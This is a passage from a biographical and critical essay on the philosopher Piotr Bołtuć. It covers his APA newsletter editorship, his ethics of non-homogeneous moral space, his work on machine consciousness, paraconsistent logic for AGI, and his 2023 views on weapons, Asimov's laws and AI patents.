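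He also published his own work in the newsletter. His CV lists "Mary's Acquaintance" in fall 2014 and his paper on consciousness as hardware in spring 2015. But he made room for opposing views too. The spring 2015 issue included Luciano Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L.* (2015), which mocks both those who expect superintelligence and those who insist that machines can never think. Floridi wrote that "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer" true AI, while Bołtuć's paper explained what engineering consciousness would involve.

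Teaching was the newsletter subject closest to the committee's original task. The fall 2018 issue had three articles on philosophy online, a subject Bołtuć knew well from Springfield. Fritz McDonald, a professor, gave a mixed report on live online classes. Adrienne Anderson, a student, was sceptical of online courses because hers had little live contact. Jeff Harmon, an administrator, wrote about the competition for students.

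### The end of the committee

Bołtuć's editorship ended because the APA closed the committee. By fall 2018 its members knew that it would close on 30 June 2020. The association's board had decided to close the Committee on Philosophy and Law at the same time. In a comment on *Why did the APA Board terminate the "Committee on Philosophy and Law"* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, that committee's outgoing chair said that the news came by email, without warning or consultation, and that when members pressed for an explanation, the answer was roughly that nobody needed the committee any longer.

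This explanation comes from someone angry enough to leave the APA, and it was about law, but it could easily have applied to computers too. On paper, the committee's job was still to tell philosophers how to use computers, which they hardly needed in 2018. The APA had asked the committee's members to revise their charge. They had been debating it since at least 2006 and never finished, which Bołtuć and Guarini attributed to "the large number of good ideas".

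For the fall 2018 newsletter, the two of them drafted a new charge for the committee, calling it a "last ditch effort of sorts". Under it, the committee would provide forums for critical and creative discussion of information, computation, computers and robots, and would try to reach people outside philosophy. This was a fair description of what the committee already did. The draft came too late to save the committee, and Bołtuć, who had been associate chair, chaired it in its final year, 2019–2020.

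In its final weeks the committee awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize to Sloman. The American Philosophical Association's *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize* (2020) credits him with showing that an account of consciousness depends on the biochemistry and physics of the brain as well as on computation. Bołtuć could readily endorse this side of Sloman's work.

For the last issue, Bołtuć wrote a preface and chose 21 papers from the archives, which the APA listed in an email to members, *The spring 2020 APA newsletters are available* (2020). Fifteen are about consciousness and what kinds of things AI systems are, and six are about ethics and value. The selection shows that he valued argument between authors, since five of the titles name the people being answered. He included, for example, Pentti Haikonen's "Flawed Workspaces?" and a reply by Murray Shanahan, both about global workspace theory.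 He also reprinted Harman's article from his first issue.

### The Association for Philosophy and Computing

Some of those involved continued the work through a new group, the Association for Philosophy and Computing (APC), and Bołtuć has been on its coordinating committee since 2020. The APC is affiliated with the APA but is not one of its committees. The APA kept the Barwise Prize. Robin Hill introduced the 2023 winner, Gabriele Gramelsberger, at the prize ceremony, according to RWTH Aachen's *Towards a Philosophy of Digitality*. The APA has since named Dana Scott the winner for 2025 and Shannon Vallor the winner for 2026, according to Philosophy News' *APA Announces Fall 2025 Prize Winners* (2025).

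In September 2021, Bołtuć chaired the APC's first large event, a conference on philosophy and computing. It was one of ten conferences within an online summit of the International Society for the Study of Information, according to Schroeder and Burgin's *The 2021 Summit of the International Society for the Study of Information* (2022). The Philosophy and Computing APC's *Contributing Conferences Program* (2021) lists at least nine contributors to the four newsletter issues from 2016 to 2018 discussed above, including Chrisley, Tani, Manzotti, Thaler and Bringsjord. Its last item was a discussion of how the APC should follow up on the old committee.

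The AI researcher Joscha Bach organised the session on machine consciousness, which had the same mix of rival views as the newsletter. Bołtuć printed the abstracts in his editorial, *Philosophy and Computing Conference at IS4SI 2021* (2022). The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that researchers should model features of consciousness rather than try to build a conscious machine, because they do not agree on what would be sufficient for consciousness and because the attempt would be ethically risky. O'Regan saw no obstacle to machine consciousness, arguing that a machine intelligent enough to have a self and be aware of its actions would automatically feel things. Bach held that experience exists only inside a simulation and that nothing physical has it. Thomas Metzinger thought that nobody can assign a probability to artificial consciousness, and that the ethical problem is how to act without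 one.

Bołtuć argued in his own talk that his non-reductive physicalism and functionalism complement each other, since first-person consciousness is physical in the way that chemistry and biology are. Seth's objections bear on the engineering thesis because they give reasons not to attempt what Bołtuć describes, though they do not show that it is impossible.

### Journals

Bołtuć also co-edited the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* from 2009, the year it published his long article on h-consciousness. His CV gives the end date as "2014" in the list of editorial boards and "present" in a list of professional service. The 2014 date is almost certainly right. The journal later became the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, whose board he joined in 2020. The successor continued the volume numbering, with his 2014 article on Haikonen in volume 6 and his 2020 article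 on the edge of chaos in volume 7. He may have forgotten to update the "present" entry, or he may have been counting the successor.

His other editorial posts are mostly board memberships, including *E-Mentor* since 2004, the *Polish Journal of Philosophy* since 2007 and *Computation in Neural Systems* since 2021. Since 2009 he has also been on the board of *Filozofia i Nauka* ("Philosophy and Science"), a journal of the Polish Academy of Sciences. The journal helped to organise the 2021 conference, invited longer papers from it, and published his "Non-Reductive Physicalism for AGI" in 2022.

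## Writings on ethics and artificial general intelligence

Bołtuć's ethics starts from the common belief that we owe more to our own children and friends than to strangers. He defended a version of this belief for years before applying it to conscious machines in 2015. From 2022 it was also part of his work on how an AGI should handle conflicting duties.

### Moral space

Bołtuć developed the idea around the time of his second dissertation, in talks such as "Is It Sometimes Required Morally to Be Partial" (1996) and "Morality – the Concentric Circles" (1999), both listed in his CV. "Moral Neighborhoods" (2001) presents the argument for a more general audience. He set it out most fully in the 2013 article *Non-Homogenous Moral Space* (listed in his CV as "Moral Space", 2014).

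He uses "moral space" to mean everything that may be morally relevant to what someone does. The space is homogeneous if the value of an act never depends on how close the agent is to the people affected, and non-homogeneous if it sometimes does. This closeness can be temporal, spatial or social.

Impartial theories can also imply that parents should put their own children first. John Stuart Mill thought that people are better motivated to do good when they are helping their own family. Bołtuć calls such theories homogeneous, because they treat closeness only as a means. On a theory of this kind, parents should read to their children only because this makes the children happier than a social worker's reading would. Bołtuć is interested in theories on which the tie itself has moral weight.

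His main argument for them comes from the philosopher Robert Pargetter. Every ethical theory starts from some intuitions, and the feeling that we should help our own child before a stranger is as strong and basic as any. If we discard it, we have no clear reason to keep the others. The usual reply is that ethics consists of universal claims, so conflicting intuitions must be confused. Bołtuć thinks this only avoids the problem by definition. A better reply would be that some intuitions survive reflection less well than others, and that loyalty to one's own group has a bad record.

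On Pargetter's view, it may be right for me to help my friend Frank instead of your friend Paul, and right for you to do the opposite. Bołtuć compares these duties, which are objective but "curve" around people, to the positions of objects in physics after Einstein, which we can state only relative to a frame of reference.

He takes the formal structure from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that "this is good", like "the sun is setting", can be true from some positions and false from others. Sen distinguished three ways a moral theory can be neutral between people. In the table, Aᵢ(j) means that, from person i's position, person j is permitted to do a certain act.

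| Kind of neutrality | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Doer | Aᵢ(i) ⇔ Aᵢ(j) | I judge your doing it as I judge my own |
| Viewer | Aᵢ(i) ⇔ Aⱼ(i) | You and I judge my doing it alike |
| Self-evaluation | Aᵢ(i) ⇔ Aⱼ(j) | I may do it by my lights just when you may by yours |

If any two of these hold for everyone, the third does too, so a theory cannot give up just one. Bołtuć concentrates on giving up viewer neutrality. Without it, two people can judge the same outcome differently and both be right.

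The legal philosopher Donald Regan objected that this leads to moral conflicts with no way to settle them. Sen answered that if our obligations really conflict, a theory that hid the conflict would be wrong. Regan also asked why anyone should judge from her own position rather than someone else's. Sen appealed to social identity, arguing that reasons come with being someone's mother or the head physician of a hospital. Bołtuć accepts this but admits that many moral philosophers reject it, and that his defence may therefore lack generality.

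Derek Parfit's objection to partiality is harder to answer. Suppose you and I can each spare our own child a small harm or spare the other's child a larger one. If we both put our own child first, both children suffer the larger harm, so partiality defeats its own aims. Bołtuć replies that Parfit fails to distinguish situations where everyone can gain by cooperating from those where no such gains are left and one side can win only if the other loses. He thinks morality may not settle who should win in the second kind, so the winner has to be chosen some other way, such as by an auction or an entrance exam, and we must accept that moral outcomes depend partly on luck. That is a reasonable account of competition, but Parfit's parents can both gain by cooperating, and partiality still requires each of them to break any deal they make.

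In the end Bołtuć claims only that a non-homogeneous theory is defensible. He does not say how steep the curve should be.

### The curve around conscious machines

In an interview released in August 2015 on his podcast, TechEmergence, Daniel Faggella raised a problem about machines with Bołtuć. People tend to give more moral weight to beings with more consciousness, so if engineers built a machine more conscious than we are, it would seem to matter more morally than we do.

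Bołtuć replied that this follows only in a homogeneous moral space. In his example, he owes more to his own child than to a neighbour's, even if both are equally conscious. Faggella quotes him as saying that "there is curvature of moral space around us" and "there is nothing wrong about it". He also warned that people can curve this space too far, as in extreme tribalism, and recommended respect for whatever forms of consciousness come to exist.

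The argument probably does not protect humans as such. Lange (2022), in an overview of the debate, describes partiality as special concern for ourselves and for people with whom we have a special personal relationship. Most humans are strangers to us, and someone who had lived with a conscious robot for ten years would be closer to the robot than to those strangers. The robots would presumably have curves of their own. If they favoured one another, Bołtuć's theory would give us no neutral grounds for calling them wrong.

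### Church-Turing lovers

Curvature affects how much we owe to others, but Bołtuć also needed to explain why consciousness matters. He had already argued in *Czy podmiotowość epistemiczna ma znaczenie moralne?* ("Does Epistemic Subjectivity Have Moral Impact?", 2007) that being a subject of experience matters morally. He made the point more memorably in a 2011 talk, which he developed into *Church-Turing Lovers* (2017), a chapter in a collection on robot ethics.

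A Church-Turing lover is a sex robot that does everything a human lover does, at any level of detail, but has no first-person consciousness. It says "I love you", intends to please its partner, and has emotions of a computational sort. The name alludes to the Church-Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a computer can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following fixed rules.

Bołtuć asks whether you would care if your partner turned out not to be conscious, even though nothing you could observe would change. If you would, you care about more than what your partner does. He concludes that we have reason to care about other people's consciousness even if it is epiphenomenal, meaning that the brain produces it but it has no effects of its own.

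William James raised a similar puzzle about an "automatic sweetheart" over a century ago, and thought that nobody would accept her as a full equivalent because we crave inward sympathy and recognition. *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists*, which takes its title from his phrase, also discusses whether such a robot would be as satisfying as a person or we would have reason to feel something was wrong.

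The best objection is that the conscious lover might disappoint us too. People want their partners to say "I love you" *because* of what they feel. If feelings have no effects, no one has ever said it for that reason, and a human lover's words come from the same sort of mechanism as the robot's. So our reaction to the robot may show only that we value consciousness that affects what people do.

Bołtuć's conclusion would be easier to defend with an example about pain than with one about love. A patient might be awake but unable to move during an operation, and later remember nothing. Even if her pain has no effects, it is bad for her, and we have reason to prevent it. In the robot case, we also want our lovers to enjoy our company, for their sake as well as our own.

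The chapter also has a scale of humanoid robots. It builds on the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that we like robots more as they become more human-like, until they are close enough to seem eerie, and then like them again once they are nearly indistinguishable from us. Many experiments have since found a dip of this kind. Bołtuć adds another valley on the far side:

| Level | Description |
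|---|---|
| Minimally humanoid | A toy with a face and limbs, such as a teddy bear |
| Bottom of the Uncanny Valley | Human-like enough to repel people, as some sex dolls do |
| Silver Standard | Looks nearly human |
| Gold Standard | Passes for human at the relevant level of detail |
| Platinum Standard | A little better than a human |
| Uncanny Valley of Perfection | Better than a human by too wide a margin |
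| Slope of the Angels | Past being humanoid, and regarded with awe |

He returned to this in "Uncanny Robots of Perfection" (2021), written with Thomas Connelly. A companion who was always wittier and kinder than anyone we knew would plausibly unsettle us. But the experiments on Mori's valley mostly concern robots and faces that fall short of looking human, so they are not evidence of a similar valley for robots that surpass us. The scale also starts with looks and ends with general superiority, and one could occur without the other, since a plain metal box might be far wiser than we are without seeming uncanny.

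### Paraconsistent ethics

Bołtuć presented "Moral Space for Paraconsistent AGI" at an AGI conference in Seattle in August 2022. In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails everything. For example, if P is both true and false, then "P or the moon is made of cheese" is true because P is true. But P is also false, so the other half must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. A paraconsistent logic blocks this inference, usually at the last step, because if P can be both true and false, its being false no longer shows that the other half is true. A system that reasons this way can hold a contradiction without drawing false conclusions about everything else.

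This matters for ethics because duties conflict. Suppose a care robot has promised an elderly man to keep his private affairs secret, and he then has several bad falls that his daughter ought to know about. The robot ought to tell her, and it also ought not to. In standard logics of obligation, if you ought to do something, then it is not the case that you ought to refrain from it. The robot's two duties therefore produce a contradiction, from which it could derive a duty to do anything, including locking the daughter out. With a paraconsistent logic, it could accept both duties without deriving anything absurd.

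Bołtuć bases his case for giving an AGI a paraconsistent logic on the work of several writers, whom he also brings together in his 2023 article, *Philosophy as a Theory over Theories*. The logician Zach Weber had applied paraconsistent logic to ethics, and Ben Goertzel extended this to human action and goals in general, and then to AI. From the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, Bołtuć takes the finding that people have at least five moral senses, concerned with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, to which Haidt later added liberty. We make compromises among them case by case, with no higher value by which to rank them. Similarly, W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, each of which counts but can give way to a weightier one. Bołtuć had been defending reasons of this kind since a student talk in 1995. He concludes that a robot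 companion would need a largely paraconsistent logic to get on with us smoothly, without patronising us.

Ross doesn't fit well in this group. The robot's promise is a reason to stay silent and the falls are a reason to speak, but these reasons don't contradict each other. Once the robot has weighed them, it has one duty, though it may also need to apologize. Haidt's findings describe how people actually judge, so they don't show that the right answers are contradictory. Joshua Greene, whom Bołtuć cites alongside Haidt, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same field. He argues that because our moral feelings clash, we need a common measure, which he finds in utilitarianism.

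Goertzel's own version, in *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, is more useful to an engineer. It considers whether a man called David should undergo an enhancement. No one who has had it regrets it, and it would preserve his marriage, but it goes against his values and he might not be the same person afterward. Goertzel records the evidence for and against as separate values. This lets the system distinguish a dilemma, where both values are high, from a lack of information, where both are low, whereas a single probability would be one half in either case.

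None of this settles what the robot should do about the daughter. Moral space might help by giving a duty more weight the closer the robot is to the person concerned. But it also removes many of the contradictions that were supposed to require a new logic. If helping Frank is good from my position and not good from yours, we don't contradict each other because, on Sen's account, the position is part of the judgement. Paraconsistent logic would then have a role only in conflicts within a single position.

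### Traffic lights and a microphone

The examples in the 2023 article have the same weakness. Bołtuć asks us to describe a working traffic light, which is green at 10:00 and red at 10:02. He calls the description paraconsistent because what is true of the light depends on the time. But "green at 10:00" and "not green at 10:02" are consistent in ordinary logic, since adding the times removes the contradiction between "green" and "not green". The exact instant of the change would be a better example, because some paraconsistent logicians, notably Graham Priest, hold that a changing thing can be in both states at that instant.

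His other example is a conference where a complicated new microphone would not work with the rest of the equipment, delaying a talk by Joscha Bach by about 20 minutes. Bołtuć links this to Goertzel's idea, described in *Paraconsistent Interzones* (2021), of a space that tolerates limited inconsistency and so allows stricter systems to exchange information. Two hospitals whose records give different blood types for the same patient would need something like this, but the microphone problem was a failed connection rather than a conflict between pieces of information.

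Bołtuć also disagrees with Goertzel's expectation that much smarter beings could get rid of the inconsistencies in human behaviour. He thinks such beings would balance even more goals and values than humans do, so their inconsistencies would be subtler and nearly everywhere.

### AlphaGo Zero and self-driving cars

Most of the 2023 article is about what philosophy is for. When Bołtuć was five or six, his mother told him that philosophy is the sum of the general theories of the interesting sciences, and a theory of that sum. He changes this to "a theory *built upon* this sum", because he wants philosophers to construct a picture of the world from the sciences instead of only studying scientific method. He thinks AGI is now changing that picture as much as Copernicus and Darwin did. Luciano Floridi ranks Turing with Copernicus and Darwin, as Bołtuć did in earlier work, but Bołtuć now compares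 Turing to John the Baptist, who prepared the way.

His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human examples. He writes that after eight hours it surpassed the AlphaGo that people had helped to train. The figure in the 2017 *Nature* paper he cites is 36 hours, and the eight-hour figure comes from an early paper on a successor, AlphaZero. This mistake matters less than his inference that AIs that train themselves will also be better at logistics, engineering, politics and even discovery, because these can in principle be written as series of strategic games. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and nothing hidden, and a program can easily play millions of games. Politics has none of these features, and much of it falls under an exception that Bołtuć himself makes for complex social situations, which he thinks people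 still understand better. Today's leading general-purpose models are also not purely self-trained, since they learn first from an enormous amount of human writing and then improve by trial and error.

He also calls it "hardly controversial" that AI-driven cars are at least six times safer than average human drivers, but gives no source. The claim was bold for 2023, though not far off for one company. That December, Waymo's researchers reported that over about 7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which means humans would have had between six and seven times as many. The reduction in police-reported crashes was only 57%. Waymo's later figures, over many more miles, show roughly 80% fewer injury crashes. These results cover one developer in selected cities and don't support Bołtuć's further claim that letting AI drive in extreme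 conditions is a moral necessity, since there has been much less testing in those conditions.

### Weapons, robot servants and DABUS

Bołtuć opposes the rule that humans must always be in charge of lethal weapons. His example is BrahMos, an Indian and Russian missile that flies at Mach 2.8. The operators of a modern air-defence system would have over 70 seconds to react to it, according to a Quora answer he cites. In a surprise attack, however, people might have seven seconds or less, and he thinks human involvement would then mostly do harm.

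This is a good argument for automatic defences against missiles, which navies have used for decades. It doesn't extend to weapons that seek out people, because there is usually more time to decide and critics worry about who would answer for a wrongful killing. Speed also makes mistakes harder to catch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot it down, killing both airmen. Bołtuć could argue that the humans added nothing, while his opponents could reply that the crew needed more time and better information, and that removing them would not have saved the jet.

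He is harsher about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and may protect itself only when doing so doesn't conflict with those two duties. Bołtuć calls this strict servitude and "in principle racist", because the laws never recognise robots as rational beings. The year before, in *Transhumanities as the Pinnacle and a Bridge*, Boltuc (2022) had called for humanities designed for advanced AI, drawing on Kant's view that ethics applies to all rational beings. By 2023 he found Kant too formal, but he still held that ethics applies to all rational beings.

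The case for obedience is that nobody can yet check an advanced system's values well enough to trust it with the freedom to refuse. Bołtuć's own work suggests another answer to the complaint against Asimov. If a Church-Turing lover lacks the consciousness that gives us reason to care how a partner feels, it is hard to see how servitude could wrong a robot that also lacks it. He would have to say either that rationality is enough for moral standing, which makes consciousness less important than he usually thinks, or that the complaint applies only to conscious robots.

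The article's legal example is DABUS, an AI system built by Stephen Thaler, whose interview on "imagination engines" Bołtuć had published in the newsletter. Thaler applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing beacon, and named DABUS as the inventor. Bołtuć thinks the courts, apart from an Australian judge and a few others, rejected the applications with "blunt philosophical platitudes" about human dignity. But the US appeals court that ruled against Thaler in 2022 relied on the Patent Act, which requires an inventor to be an "individual", and on earlier cases that interpreted the word to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result under British patent law in December 2023. The Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, had ruled for Thaler in 2021, but a full bench of the same court overturned the decision the next year.

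Bołtuć also confuses inventing with owning. He writes that it would be misappropriation for Thaler to claim ownership of the patents, but Thaler did claim ownership, because he owned the machine. He only declined to call himself the inventor. The strongest argument for Bołtuć's position is that if a machine does the inventing and the law requires a human name, applicants have a reason to lie. But patents exist largely to reward people for inventing and publishing, and DABUS needs no reward. Legislators could protect machine-made inventions without treating the machine as an inventor.

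Bołtuć doesn't want AI to run companies yet. He says AIs don't understand social context well enough, and that society needs to shift gradually towards letting them manage day-to-day operations. He suggests that the shift may start in emergencies, such as fast-moving combat or split-second investment decisions. One objection is that mistakes spread fastest in such situations. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up within the hour. A cautious handover would begin with slower work, such as scheduling or bookkeeping, where people can notice an error and undo it.

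Bołtuć thinks fear has distorted the debate. He reports that the office of a well-known American politician asked him and several colleagues to describe the drawbacks of advanced AI. He offered to cover the advantages as well, but heard nothing more.

### Natural-like AGI and Simuli

Bołtuć's other 2023 paper on AGI, *Alien Versus Natural-Like Artificial General Intelligences* (Schneider and Bołtuć 2023), is about what kind of mind to build. It contrasts systems modelled on animal and human minds with systems that work in some other way. Bołtuć presented it in Stockholm that June with Howard Schneider, who designs brain-inspired AI architectures. Large language models are the obvious candidates for the alien side, and the references include the paper that introduced their basic design. In *Philosophy as a Theory over Theories*, Bołtuć classes ChatGPT among "low-scope" systems, which he says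 can be recognised by their catastrophic failure when someone tries to retrain them.

His wish for a robot companion that shares our untidy values also points towards the natural-like side. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues reject the goal of replicating humans and find the standard arguments for it morally unacceptable. They would prefer varied intelligences that complement ours and can collaborate with us. Such systems would still need to understand how people think and feel, so a companion could meet many of Bołtuć's requirements without having a mind like ours.

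He joined the AGI start-up Simuli the month after the Stockholm conference. Rachel St. Clair leads its research team with Goertzel and Binoy Sayed, according to the University of Illinois Springfield. In the author's note to his 2023 article he calls himself an adviser, which is probably a more accurate description of a philosopher's role there. The article praises Goertzel and St. Clair's work, so it is not a disinterested assessment of the field. In October 2023 he spoke on the social, economic and legal effects of the move from AI to AGI at Simuli's forum "Towards Safe AGI" in Eugene, Oregon. His university profile lists no later talks and no publications after 2023.
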